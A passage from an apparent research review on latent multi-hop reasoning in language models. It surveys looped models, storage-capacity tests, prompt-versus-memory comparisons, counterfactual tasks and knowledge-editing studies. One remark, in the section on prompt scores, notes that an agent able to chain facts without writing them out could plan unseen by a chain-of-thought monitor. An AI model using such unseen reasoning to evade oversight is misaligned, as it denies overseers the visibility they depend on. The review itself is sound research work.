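where the sum covers the T tokens after the first. The difference matters because many tokens are unpredictable. After "Ana's mentor's", the next word could be "city", "instrument" or any other relation. A model that trains on every token can lower its loss by learning which of these happened to follow in the training data, which doesn't help it find the answer.

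*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared the two losses in a world with two separate populations of 500 entities. The training data contained all the single facts but combined facts only from the first population, so questions about the second were OO questions. An ordinary eight-layer model and two looped models got at most 1.2% of these right with either loss.

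Zhang and Chen therefore designed Baton, a family of looped models that make composition easier. Between the two passes through its layers, a Baton model converts its prediction of the bridge into the form in which entity names normally enter the model. The second pass can then process the bridge almost as if its name had appeared in the question. The table gives average accuracy on OO questions at its peak and at the end of training.

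| Model | Answers only: peak | Answers only: end | Every token: peak | Every token: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100% | At least 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |

Baton-H fails when trained on every token because it has to work out the bridge at the same position where the loss trains it to predict the next relation, and the two tasks conflict. When Zhang and Chen stopped training it on that one token, its peak score rose from 0% to 93%, though the score later fell to 6%.

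Baton-Q₀ avoids this conflict by computing the bridge in a separate part of the model that has no prediction target, yet its accuracy still declines. At the end of training it still answered every single-hop question about the second population correctly, so it had retained the facts. In 17 of 18 runs it also identified the right bridge for at least 86% of the two-hop questions, so the failure is in the second hop.

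The researchers then replaced the unpredictable tokens with evenly spread probabilities, so that learning chance patterns in the training data wouldn't help the model. Peak accuracy rose to 93%, but accuracy still declined afterward. In that version, the decline disappeared only when they also limited training on two-hop sentences to the answer. They don't know why training on the other tokens in those sentences causes the decline.

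Training on answers alone made composition easier for Baton, so that training method probably doesn't explain why standard models failed OO questions in other studies. Positive results are less secure, because a model that composes well when trained only on answers might do worse with the loss normally used to train language models. Because of the decline, an experimenter who tests only the finished model could also miss an ability it had earlier in training.

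It is still unknown whether every-token training would undo the II success of a standard model. Zhang and Chen's standard and looped baselines scored below 32% even on new questions about the first population, so they had little success to undo. Their training data had only one two-hop sentence per single fact overall, or two per fact about the first population. Wang and colleagues used a ratio of 3.6 or more, and the looped models that succeeded elsewhere trained on roughly seven or more.

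### Using model size to rule out memorization

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) supplements held-out questions with another test of composition, based on how much a model would have to store. A model that memorizes every two-hop answer needs far more storage than one that stores the facts and combines them. If a model answers correctly but is too small to hold all the answers, it must be using a method that needs less storage.

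The researchers invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people. Each had 17 relations to other people, such as mother or boss, and four other attributes, such as a birth city. Picking one of V equally likely values takes log₂ V bits of information. The total for each way of storing the data is

each fact once = N log₂ N₀ + N × Σ log₂ Vₐ

each fact twice = N log₂ N₀ + 2 × N × Σ log₂ Vₐ

every two-hop answer = N log₂ N₀ + R × N × Σ log₂ Vₐ,

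where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (about 400 billion), Vₐ the number of possible values of attribute a, and R the number of relations that can be a first hop. Storing each fact twice corresponds to Wang and colleagues' explanation, with one copy in the lower layers and another in the upper layers.

This calculation uses 10,000 people and, for simplicity, only the 17 relations. Each fact takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, so one person's facts take about 226 bits and the name another 38.5. Allen-Zhu and Li found earlier that well-trained models can store about 2 bits per parameter, which gives the minimum model size for each method. The last column uses a lower estimate of 1.6 bits per parameter.

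| What the model stores | Total information | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters at 1.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact once | 2.6 million bits | 1.3 million | 1.7 million |
| Each fact twice | 4.9 million bits | 2.5 million | 3.1 million |
| Every two-hop answer | 38.8 million bits | 19.4 million | 24.2 million |

A model with 4 million parameters that answered all the questions correctly could not have memorized the answers separately. In practice, small models rarely answer everything correctly, so the researchers estimated how much each one had learned:

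information stored = total information − the model's remaining uncertainty,

where the remaining uncertainty is its total loss over the facts, measured in bits. For two-hop questions, they had to infer the loss on each hop from the loss on the final answer.

The models had 250,000 to 15 million parameters. Without chain of thought (CoT), the results best fit a model that stores each fact twice. With CoT, the models stored information more efficiently than two copies would allow, and approached the efficiency expected from storing each fact once. This makes sense because a model that writes down the bridge entity can look up both facts in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each.

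One set of models, trained on data in which each person had only four relations, memorized the answers. With fewer two-hop answers to learn, learning them reduced the loss faster than learning the single facts. The models filled their limited capacity with separate answers and never learned to compose. Their storage matched the prediction for memorizing every answer, and they failed every kind of held-out question. These models are a useful check on the method because they behaved differently from the others and the method gave a different result for them.

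The evidence against memorization is stronger than the evidence that models store each fact twice. In the example, memorizing every answer takes about eight times as much information as storing each fact twice, so a moderate error in the assumed capacity wouldn't change the conclusion. Storing facts twice takes less than twice as much information as storing them once, which leaves little room for error. The researchers assumed a capacity of 2 bits per parameter but measured only about 1.6 on single-hop questions. On two-hop questions, counting each fact twice gave estimates close to 2 bits, more than the models should have been able to hold if their capacity was 1.6. The estimates also relied on rough approximations, and the pattern was less consistent in 12-layer models than in four-layer ones.

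The researchers also held out seven kinds of combination, such as every two-hop question with a particular person as the bridge. Without CoT, models succeeded only when the researchers held out individual questions and kept other training questions that used each fact in the same position. This agrees with the II results and with the failure on IO and OO questions. It disagrees with the success on OI questions, because these models could not use a fact as a first hop unless they had been trained on it in that position.

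Limited capacity may explain the disagreement. The eight-layer models that succeeded on OI questions had over 50 million parameters for 40,000 facts, while many of these models had barely enough capacity for what they were learning. No one seems to have tested this by repeating the OI experiment with progressively smaller models.

Outsiders can't easily apply the storage test to a commercial model because they would need to know how much information its training data contains. The researchers could calculate that amount only because they generated their own data.

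## The same chain with facts in the prompt or in the weights

A model that fails a two-hop question about facts it has learned may be unable to combine facts, or it may have trouble retrieving them from its weights. Experimenters can try to separate these explanations by testing the same chain with both facts stated in the prompt and again with the model having to recall them. Models score much higher when the prompt states the facts. This doesn't establish that retrieval is the only problem, because following names through a prompt may be a different computation from looking up two stored facts.

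### ImplicitHop

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, compared the two sources of facts for chains of up to six hops. They built the chains by random walks through Wikidata, starting at one popular entity and repeatedly following a relation to the next. They used 30 relations that have a single answer, such as a film's director or a person's father. One two-hop question asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. The researchers removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't next to each other in it, or if an entity's name appeared inside an earlier one's. They kept 200 chains of each length and tested models with reasoning switched off, in three conditions:

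- Memory only: the prompt gives no supporting facts. A chain counts for a model only if the model answers every single-hop question in it correctly.
- Prompt only: the prompt states the facts but gives every entity an invented name, so memory can't supply the answer. It also contains 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so the model can't just pick the only birth year it sees.
- Both: the prompt states the facts under their real names, among 16 real decoy chains.

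On two-hop chains, the open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron all scored 100% when the facts were in the prompt and 37–64% when they had to recall the facts from their weights. On three-hop chains, they still scored at least 94% with the facts in the prompt. On chains of four or more hops, none scored above 12% from memory.

Three weaknesses in the memory test probably make this gap look smaller than it is, because each would tend to raise the memory scores. Detkov and colleagues checked for direct links in Wikidata but didn't search training text, so a web page could still state some of the combined facts. They also didn't delete the subject from the questions to see whether the model could still guess the answers. And they describe the knowledge check only for the memory condition, where it selects chains of familiar facts.

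Accuracy with the facts in the prompt also falls as chains get longer. Kimi scored 99% with three hops, 81% with four, 58% with five and 29% with six. Picking the end of one of the 17 chains at random would score about 6%. DeepSeek had fallen to that level by five hops and Nemotron by six. Kimi kept 82% of its score from three hops to four, but only half from five to six. As with Gemini 3 Pro on Greenblatt's questions, this steepening decline may mean that the model was running out of layers.

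Prompt length could also contribute, since 17 chains contain 51 facts when each chain has three hops and 102 when each has six. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that adding unrelated essay text between the evidence and the question made two open models less accurate, even when they could still retrieve all the evidence.

Models scored highest when they had both sources. With six hops, they scored 36–71% with both, 4–29% from the prompt alone, and 2–6% from memory alone. If a model succeeded only when at least one source would have been enough by itself, and the two were independent, it would score at most 1 − (0.71 × 0.94) = 33%. The models must therefore have gained something from having real names and written facts together.

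It is unclear what they gained. A model could skip part of the written chain by recalling a fact, or it might find real names easier to track than invented ones. It could also use memory to choose among the 17 possible endings. If the chain starts with a French film and only two endings are connected with France, the model can guess well without following the chain. It only has to recognize a plausible answer, which is easier than producing one. The 36–71% therefore doesn't measure composition from either source.

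### Why the same models fail on graphs

In the same paper, these models perform badly on a task that looks similar. The prompt lists the links of a random graph, a network of 50–60 nodes with meaningless two-letter labels and about three links per node, in the form "AB-CD, YE-LY". The model must name a node exactly two hops from a given start. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron almost never failed when they had to name a direct neighbor instead, but they scored between 9% and 40% with two hops.

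Unlike a chain, a graph branches. Finding the director of *Jaws* means following one link, but a node in the graph has several links, and the question doesn't specify which to take. "Exactly two hops" refers to the shortest path, so a node that the model reaches in two steps is wrong if it also has a direct link to the start.

However, the strict wording explains little of the failure. In a graph like this, a model that took two steps along randomly chosen links would end up back at its starting node about 32% of the time, and about 6% of its other endpoints would be direct neighbors of the start. It would still be right about 0.68 × 0.94 = 64% of the time, well above the best of the three models. Naming any other node at random would be right about 14% of the time, and the weakest model did no better. With three hops, roughly a quarter of the nodes are correct answers, and the models scored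 12–24%.

Branching may be the main difficulty. A model that writes its steps can choose one neighbor and continue from there. Without writing them, it may carry forward a blend of all the neighbors. Each neighbor links back to the start, so the start would then be a stronger candidate than any correct node. This is speculation, but Detkov and colleagues could test it by checking whether accuracy is higher for start nodes with only one neighbor. Even without chaining, the models had trouble handling several links at once, counting a node's direct neighbors correctly only 43–69% of the time.

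The 100% score on two-hop chains therefore applies when only one fact can continue the chain at each step. It doesn't show that these models can combine any two facts in a prompt.

### Base models that fail on short chains

Smaller models can fail even without branching. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1–2 trillion tokens of web text. Some were Transformers, the standard design for language models. Others used designs that need less computation and compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory.

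The two-hop test has seven sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asks for the birth year of one of the new people. Choosing one of the three stated years at random would score 33.3%.

Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers scored more than five percentage points away from chance, which was 33.3%. They scored about 50%. If they guessed whenever they failed to follow the link, they followed it (50 − 33.3) ÷ (100 − 33.3) = 25% of the time. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the prompt. The models could read the individual facts, since they scored 99–100% when the prompt gave five people's birth years and asked for one of them.

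| | Detkov and colleagues, chains | Detkov and colleagues, graphs | Allen-Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | None | About three links per node | None |
| Distractors | 16 other chains | The rest of the network | Two other pairs of people |
| Wording | Named relations, such as "director" | "Exactly two hops" between labels | "Born in the same year as" |
| Models | DeepSeek, Kimi, Nemotron | DeepSeek, Kimi, Nemotron | Models with web pretraining only |
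| Two-hop score | 100% | 9–40% | About 33%, or 50% for the largest Transformers |

Both ImplicitHop tests used the same three models, so the difference in scores between them must come from the tasks. Allen-Zhu's task resembles the chains and has fewer distractors, so model size and training more likely explain the low scores on it. The phrase about birth years doesn't explain them, because other wordings and other attributes, such as cities and colleges, gave similar results. But these were base models, which weren't trained to answer questions, and the prompt contained no worked examples.

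Lack of training on the task seems to be a large part of the problem. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prompted the base model Llama 2 7B with one or more two-hop chains. The model did well with a single chain. Adding a second chain halved the probability it gave to the right answer and made it about as likely to name the end of the wrong chain. It had apparently learned that the answer comes at the end of a chain, but not how to tell which chain. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts, each with one distracting chain, it could usually pick the right chain out of five.

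Allen-Zhu argues that skills like this are hard to add after pretraining and recommends including examples of reasoning over a prompt from early on. The Llama result suggests that fine-tuning can quickly add this skill, at least for prompts like those in the fine-tuning data. Models such as Kimi have had far more post-training than the Llama 2 base model, which may help explain their perfect two-hop scores.

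### Other comparisons of prompt and memory

A prompt that contains only one chain is a poor test of composition, because a model can give the right answer without following any links. This weakens an otherwise useful comparison in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025), which tested the same invented facts in the prompt and in the weights, for example that A is the mother of B and that B studied at C. After training on the facts, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B combined them correctly 14–36% of the time, depending on how long it had first spent memorizing the mothers. With the two facts in the prompt, it scored 95%, but it could have done so by naming the only place of study mentioned there. The scoring also accepted the right answer anywhere in a 50-token response, so the model could have written B before giving the answer.

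Balesni and colleagues tested their invented couples this way by giving Llama 3 8B, without fine-tuning, the facts of the relevant chain and ten distractor chains in random order. It answered some two-hop questions correctly without chain of thought (CoT), whereas fine-tuning on the same kind of facts in separate documents had left it at chance. But the two tests have different baselines. A model that picks one of the eleven cities in the prompt will be right about 9% of the time, so accuracy above zero doesn't show that it followed the chain.

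Greenblatt's lookup tables provide stronger evidence for a larger model. For each hop in the multi-hop dataset, Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of every possible value, such as the physicist who won the Nobel Prize each year. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. No model had clearly beaten chance on four-hop questions from memory. The tables use real names, so memory could have helped, but memory alone can't account for most of the four-hop score. Greenblatt cautioned that the model can do the task without any knowledge by matching the exact text at each hop.

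### Matching names is different from recalling facts

To find out how such matching works, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer Transformer on prompts with five two-hop chains. It guessed among the chains at first, then learned to answer perfectly after an abrupt improvement at around 800 training steps. It relied on attention, the mechanism that lets a model bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Suppose the prompt states that Ana's mentor is Bram and that Bram lives in Lima, and asks where Ana's mentor lives:

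1. In the first layer, each entity receives a copy of the one before it in its fact, so "Bram" carries a note of "Ana" and "Lima" a note of "Bram".
2. In the second layer, the question's "Ana" finds the entity whose note says "Ana", and copies "Bram".
3. In the third layer, it finds the entity whose note says "Bram", which is "Lima".

The researchers could skip all the model's feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers, with almost no effect on its answers. Earlier research suggests that large models store most of their facts in these layers. A model could therefore learn to do this task perfectly without using the layers it would need to recall stored facts. The model was tiny, with a vocabulary of 30 symbols, so larger models may work differently. But Balesni and colleagues explain their own result in a similar way, suggesting that attention can reach both facts in the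 prompt without retrieving them from the feed-forward layers.

Written facts also allow a shortcut in time. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) contains a proof that a Transformer can follow k links through a prompt with only

⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For six links, this gives four layers, whereas the method that Guo and colleagues observed uses one layer per hop plus one, or seven. The saving is possible because different parts of the text can be processed at the same time. One layer can join the first link to the second while also joining the third to the fourth, and the next layer can join the results. A model working from memory usually can't start on the second fact until it has found the bridge, since nothing in the prompt tells it which fact to retrieve.

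The prompt condition is closer to CoT than it seems because the experimenter has already written the bridge in the prompt, along with some wrong candidates. The model has to select the bridge rather than produce it.

A high score with the facts in the prompt rules out some explanations for failure from memory, because it shows that the model can understand a two-hop question, answer immediately in the right format and use one statement to find another without writing anything down. It doesn't show that the model can use an entity it has just recalled to retrieve a second stored fact. A low score from memory doesn't point to a simple failure of recall either. The models in ImplicitHop could recall every fact when a question named the entity, but they often failed to recall the second fact when they had to work out the entity themselves. That step involves both combining and retrieving facts.

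The prompt scores may matter more than the memory scores for monitoring AI agents, because agents may find most of the facts they need in their prompts. A model that can follow three written links without CoT could do some planning that a monitor wouldn't see.

### What a fair comparison would need

The prompt and the fine-tuning data should contain the same information. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) came close to this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They wrote sets of documents in nonsense words, then either fine-tuned the model on a set or put the documents in its prompt. For the largest sets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents. They scored the model by which answer it assigned the highest probability, so it could not reason in writing first. One document stated that all glon are yomp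 and all troff are glon, and the test was whether the model would infer that all troff are yomp. On such questions, the fine-tuned model scored somewhat above chance, and the model with the documents in its prompt scored much higher.

On a larger set about categories and their properties, putting the facts in the prompt also helped with reworded single facts, so some of the benefit did not come from combining facts. It made little difference when the only fact the documents gave about a category was the broader category it belongs to. Questions about those categories are close to a pure test of composition, because the model had to go from the category to the broader one and then to its properties, without other clues.

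A fair two-hop comparison would also score the same chains in both conditions, with the same question wording and worked examples. The memory prompt should include enough unrelated facts to match the length of the other prompt. Invented facts would keep the names the same in both conditions, but the experimenter would have to teach them to the model, and fine-tuning can leave a model able to state facts but not combine them. A low memory score would therefore need a control showing that the model can combine facts taught this way with others.

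The design should also limit word matching. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) notes that models still rely heavily on matching words when they retrieve information from long prompts. It describes training examples that replace a term with the name of a broader category, so that the question and the evidence share no keywords. In a two-hop prompt, one sentence could say that someone lives in the Dutch capital and another could give a fact about Amsterdam. The model would then need to know that Amsterdam is the Dutch capital, so this control makes the prompt test harder to pass by matching words but also makes it depend partly on memory.

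Moving one fact at a time between the prompt and the weights would reveal more than moving both at once. For example, an experiment could invent a programmer, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, whose favorite language is Scala, and ask the model who created her favorite language.

| Nadia's favorite language | Creator of Scala | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | In the prompt | Find Scala in the text and match it to the second fact |
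| In the prompt | In the weights | Find Scala in the text and recall its creator |
| In the weights | In the prompt | Recall Scala and match it to the second fact |
| In the weights | In the weights | Recall Scala and then recall its creator |

A model that fails only in the last case probably has trouble recalling two facts in sequence, as one would expect if it stores the second fact in too low a layer. If it also fails in the third case, it may not be recalling Scala in a form that it can use. Success in the second case is harder to interpret, because the model may retrieve Scala's creator as soon as it reads "Scala", before it has connected the language with Nadia. None of the studies above tested all four cases. In the first and third cases, the prompt would have to name a false creator, since a model that has stored the real one could answer without using the prompt.

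## Counterfactual versions of tasks and facts

Naming a false creator of Scala in a prompt shows whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. Counterfactual variants apply this idea more widely. They keep the structure of a task but change its rules, names or facts, so that a stored answer is wrong or useless. Experimenters then compare the two versions:

drop = accuracy on the ordinary version − accuracy on the changed version.

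A correct answer to the changed version is good evidence that the model worked out the answer. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model may have relied on stored answers, ignored the change, or found the new version harder.

### Changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four models of the time 11 tasks with altered rules. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so that "10" means nine. To add 25 and 36:

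1. 5 + 6 is eleven, which is one nine and two left over. Write 2 and carry 1.
2. 2 + 3 + 1 is six. Write 6.

The answer is 62. In base 10 it would be 61, so a model that recalls the familiar answer gets it wrong. The experiment used only sums that have different answers in the two bases.

Each model also got a comprehension check, a much simpler question that depends on the same change. For base 9, the model had to give the number that comes after a given one, such as 20 after 18. A model that fails this check may fail at addition only because it didn't understand the new rule.

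The table shows results for GPT-4. The researchers told it to think step by step in every task except writing programs.

| Task | Change | Ordinary version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predicting a program's output | List positions start at 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Writing a program | List positions start at 1 instead of 0 | 83% | 41% | No separate check |
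| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | Five other word orders | 76% | 66–70% | 95–100% |
| Logical deduction | Premises that defy common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Giving the positions of objects in a room | Compass directions rotated | 98% | 9–24% | 100% |
| Drawing an object with code | Upside down | 86% | 51% | 99% |
| Fingering guitar chords | One or two strings retuned | 43% | 10–26% | 100% |
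| Naming a note in a famous melody | Another key | 64% | 45% | 94% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule reversed | 100% | 61% | 96% |

GPT-4 usually passed the checks, so misunderstanding explains little of its drop in accuracy. The results for weaker models are less clear. Claude scored 1% on base-9 addition but also failed about half of the base-9 checks.

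Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures that work only under the usual rules. The best evidence for this is the difference in scores between unusual bases. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 82% in base 8 and 23% in base 9. Both bases require the same kind of carrying, so a difference in difficulty can hardly explain the gap. Base 8 is probably more common in training text, because programmers use it.

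A procedure that works only in base 10 is still different from a stored answer. GPT-4 might have memorized the sums of two-digit numbers, since there are only 8,100 pairs. But it also got 83% of four-digit sums right in base 10, compared with 15% in base 9. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, too many to have stored individually, so it must have calculated the base-10 sums with a method it couldn't easily adapt to base 9. Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as a continuum.

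Including 16 worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's score on two-digit sums in base 9 from 39% to 88%. Much of the original drop was therefore not due to a fixed limit on the model's ability.

These figures are all for models from 2023, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the full set on current models. The nearest evidence is from 2025, when *Executable Counterfactuals* tested newer models on programs. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and o4-mini, were nearly perfect when they only had to apply a stated change and work out the new result, as in Wu and colleagues' tasks. They scored under 50% when they first had to infer something hidden from what had originally happened. Both models reason in writing, so their scores don't show what they could do without writing out steps. The 2023 experiments don't show this for GPT-4 either, because even the prompts that omitted "think step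 by step" didn't forbid it from writing out its steps.

### The dispute over letter strings

A drop in accuracy can come from added difficulty instead of memorization, as a dispute about shuffled alphabets shows. In a letter-string analogy, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the task is to change "i j k l" in the same way, to "i j k m". In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved these and other analogies about as well as people.

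Hodel and West (2023) suspected in *Response* that the model's training data had included similar problems. They shuffled the alphabet and made some problems harder by using steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on these problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found a similar drop with their own shuffled alphabets.

One shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j r. If "x y l k" changes to "x y l w", then "b f z t" should change to "b f z n", because n follows t in this alphabet. A model that falls back on the ordinary alphabet would put u at the end. If the last letter moves two places instead of one, "x y l k" changes to "x y l b", and "b f z t" changes to "b f z j".

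In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the obstacle was counting. They argued that a model has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet to solve such a problem, and that language models are known to count badly. They gave the same type of problem to people, to GPT-4, and to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than people. The version with code did about as well as people and used code only to find the positions of letters.

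This supports their explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of counting. The researchers told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out a long chain of thought. The improvement could have come from the written reasoning, the code or both. Testing a version that could reason in writing but not run code would have separated the two effects. The version with code also answered only 120 problems, compared with 600 for plain GPT-4.

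Another result is hard to explain by trouble with counting alone. In a later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) asked GPT models which letter comes just before or after a given letter in each invented alphabet, and the models were usually right. An analogy problem with a step of one requires little more than this. A model that can name the next letter but fails the analogy may have trouble combining steps, like a model that knows two facts but can't answer the two-hop question.

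People's scores are a clearer sign that difficulty matters. The people Webb and colleagues tested did worse when the step was two letters than when it was one. They hadn't memorized the shuffled alphabet, so memorization can't explain their drop in scores, and there is little reason to assume it explains all of GPT-4's.

Changes of rule in arithmetic can add steps too. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks base-8 addition into converting the numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the sum back. Suppose a model adds correctly 98% of the time and gets each of the two conversions right 80% of the time. If errors are independent, it will score

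0.80 × 0.98 × 0.80 ≈ 63%,

a drop of 35 percentage points, even if it has never stored a sum. An experimenter could estimate this effect by testing the conversions separately. Only a drop larger than the added steps predict would suggest that the model relied on memory or on a method specific to base 10.

### Changed names

Replacing names avoids some of this problem, because the reasoning stays the same. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikidata to build two collections of more than 6,000 documents with identical sentences and links, one with real names and the other with invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Dates change too, so a science fiction writer born in 1935 is born in 1974 in the invented world.

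The researchers wrote 1,200 questions that require two to four facts, each in a real and an invented version. They define the knowledge advantage gap as

KA = P_R − P_S,

where P_R is the model's score in the real world and P_S its score in the invented (synthetic) one. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| What the model receives | GPT-5-mini: real | GPT-5-mini: invented | GPT-5-mini: gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash: real | Gemini 2.0 Flash: invented | Gemini 2.0 Flash: gap |
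|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Results of repeated searches, with reasoning in between | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| All the necessary documents, plus others | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

When the models had all the documents they needed, they did slightly better with invented names than with real ones, so they could evidently combine the facts without prior knowledge of the entities. Gu and colleagues suggest that when the names are real, a model's own knowledge can distract it from the text.

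The gap in the two search conditions seems to come largely from how many relevant documents the search finds. With GPT-5-mini, a single search found 56% of the relevant documents in the real world but only 45% in the invented one. The search system uses a language model, which may work less well with unfamiliar names.

The gap without documents measures how much knowledge of the real world helps, but not how the model uses that knowledge. Suppose model A has stored answers to 20% of the questions and can't compose facts, while model B has no stored answers but answers 20% correctly by composing facts. Both score 20 in the real world and zero in the invented one, so both have a gap of 20. A score near zero in the invented world isn't evidence that a model can't compose facts, because the model has never learned that world's facts.

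SynthWorlds also doesn't test latent composition, because it prompted models to write out their thoughts before answering, even when they had no documents. An experimenter could adapt it by supplying the documents and requiring an immediate answer. ImplicitHop did something similar with short statements of fact.

### Changed facts

An experimenter can also edit one fact in a model's weights, then ask a question whose answer depends on that fact and see whether the model still gives the old answer.

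*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a large set of such tests. For example, the researchers changed the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak and asked who is married to the British prime minister. Most of the edits, though, were false. In one chain, the creator of the film character WALL-E becomes James Watt, the 18th-century engineer, and his employer, the University of Glasgow, moves its headquarters to Beijing. The question is where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, and the edits change the answer from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing.

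The researchers edited the model GPT-J with several methods. ROME changes the weights in one layer so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, and MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers. The main test had 3,000 chains of two to four facts, and GPT-J could recall every fact in them before the edits.

| GPT-J | Every fact in the chain correct | Multi-hop question correct | Multi-hop question correct with CoT |
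|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| After MEMIT | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The scoring was lenient because the model got three wordings of each question and needed to answer only one correctly. If editing had affected only recall of the separate facts, the MEMIT score should have been about 37% (0.913 × 40.5%) instead of 7%.

It would be tempting to conclude that most of the original 40.5% came from stored answers. But the scores with CoT suggest that the edits were also to blame. Even when GPT-J could write down each step, it answered only 11.8% of the questions correctly after MEMIT. It could state the new facts when asked directly but often failed to use them elsewhere. (GPT-J was also poor at using written steps, which hadn't helped it even before the edits.)

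The wrong answers are more informative than the scores. Ju and colleagues sorted the failures of GPT-J and Llama 2 7B on the same 3,000 chains. Depending on the model and the editing method, the model still gave the old answer to at least one wording of the question in 15–24% of chains, even though it answered every single-hop question correctly after the edit. They attributed these failures to stored shortcuts. In 39–58% of chains, the model gave some other wrong answer to at least one wording, which a stored answer can't explain.

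The old answer persisted more often when the subject and answer appeared together more often in Wikipedia, as expected if the model had stored a link between them. For subject-answer pairs that had appeared together more than ten times, Ju and colleagues then zeroed the units that contributed most to the original multi-hop answers. In Llama 2 edited with MEMIT, the share of chains with an old answer fell from 29% to 22%, and the share with at least one correct answer rose from 17% to 20%. These changes are not strong evidence of a shortcut, because disabling the units that support an answer could suppress it however the model had reached it.

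### Why an edited model may keep its old answer

A model can also give the old answer because it composed correctly but used a copy of a fact that the edit didn't change. *CaKE* (2025) explains how this can happen when ROME edits the second fact of a chain in a low layer. If the question names the bridge, the edited layer processes the name and the model gives the new answer. If the model has to work out the bridge itself, the bridge may form only above that layer. The model then looks up the second fact in higher layers, which still hold the old version.

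Ordinary tests of editing can miss this weakness. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that edits can be superficial even when models score almost perfectly on conventional tests. Similarly, in Shi's work on fine-tuning, models could state a new fact but not reason from it.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, directly tested the effect of which layer is edited. They used ROME to change one fact in GPT-J at different layers, then used prompts that encouraged the model to answer two-hop questions without writing any steps. In the table, "alone" means a reworded question about the edited fact.

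| Layers edited | First fact edited: alone | First fact edited: two-hop question | Second fact edited: alone | Second fact edited: two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93% | 28% | 80% | 4% |
| 20 | 32% | 3% | 28% | 10% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 98% | 23% | 92% | 40% |

Editing the second fact in layer 20 was more useful than editing it in layer 5, although the model recalled the edited fact far less reliably after the layer 20 edit. This fits the view that a model looks up the second fact in higher layers than the first. An experimenter who edits only layer 5 and still sees the old answer therefore has little reason to attribute that answer to a stored association.

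He and colleagues proposed copying each edit into several layers. With six copies, average accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. But the whole gain came from questions whose second fact had changed, which a model can get right by repeating the edited answer. For example, after an edit that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the answer to "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" is also "Spain".

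The model seems to have become too likely to repeat edited answers. After the second fact was copied into six layers, accuracy on the unedited first fact fell from 75% to 50%. In a separate test of whether edits leave related facts alone, the score fell from 76 to 17 out of 100. Some of the 40% may therefore be questions the model got right only because it repeated the edited answer. Repeating that answer didn't help when the first fact had changed, because the model still had to look up something about the new bridge. Accuracy on those questions fell slightly, from 28% to 23%.

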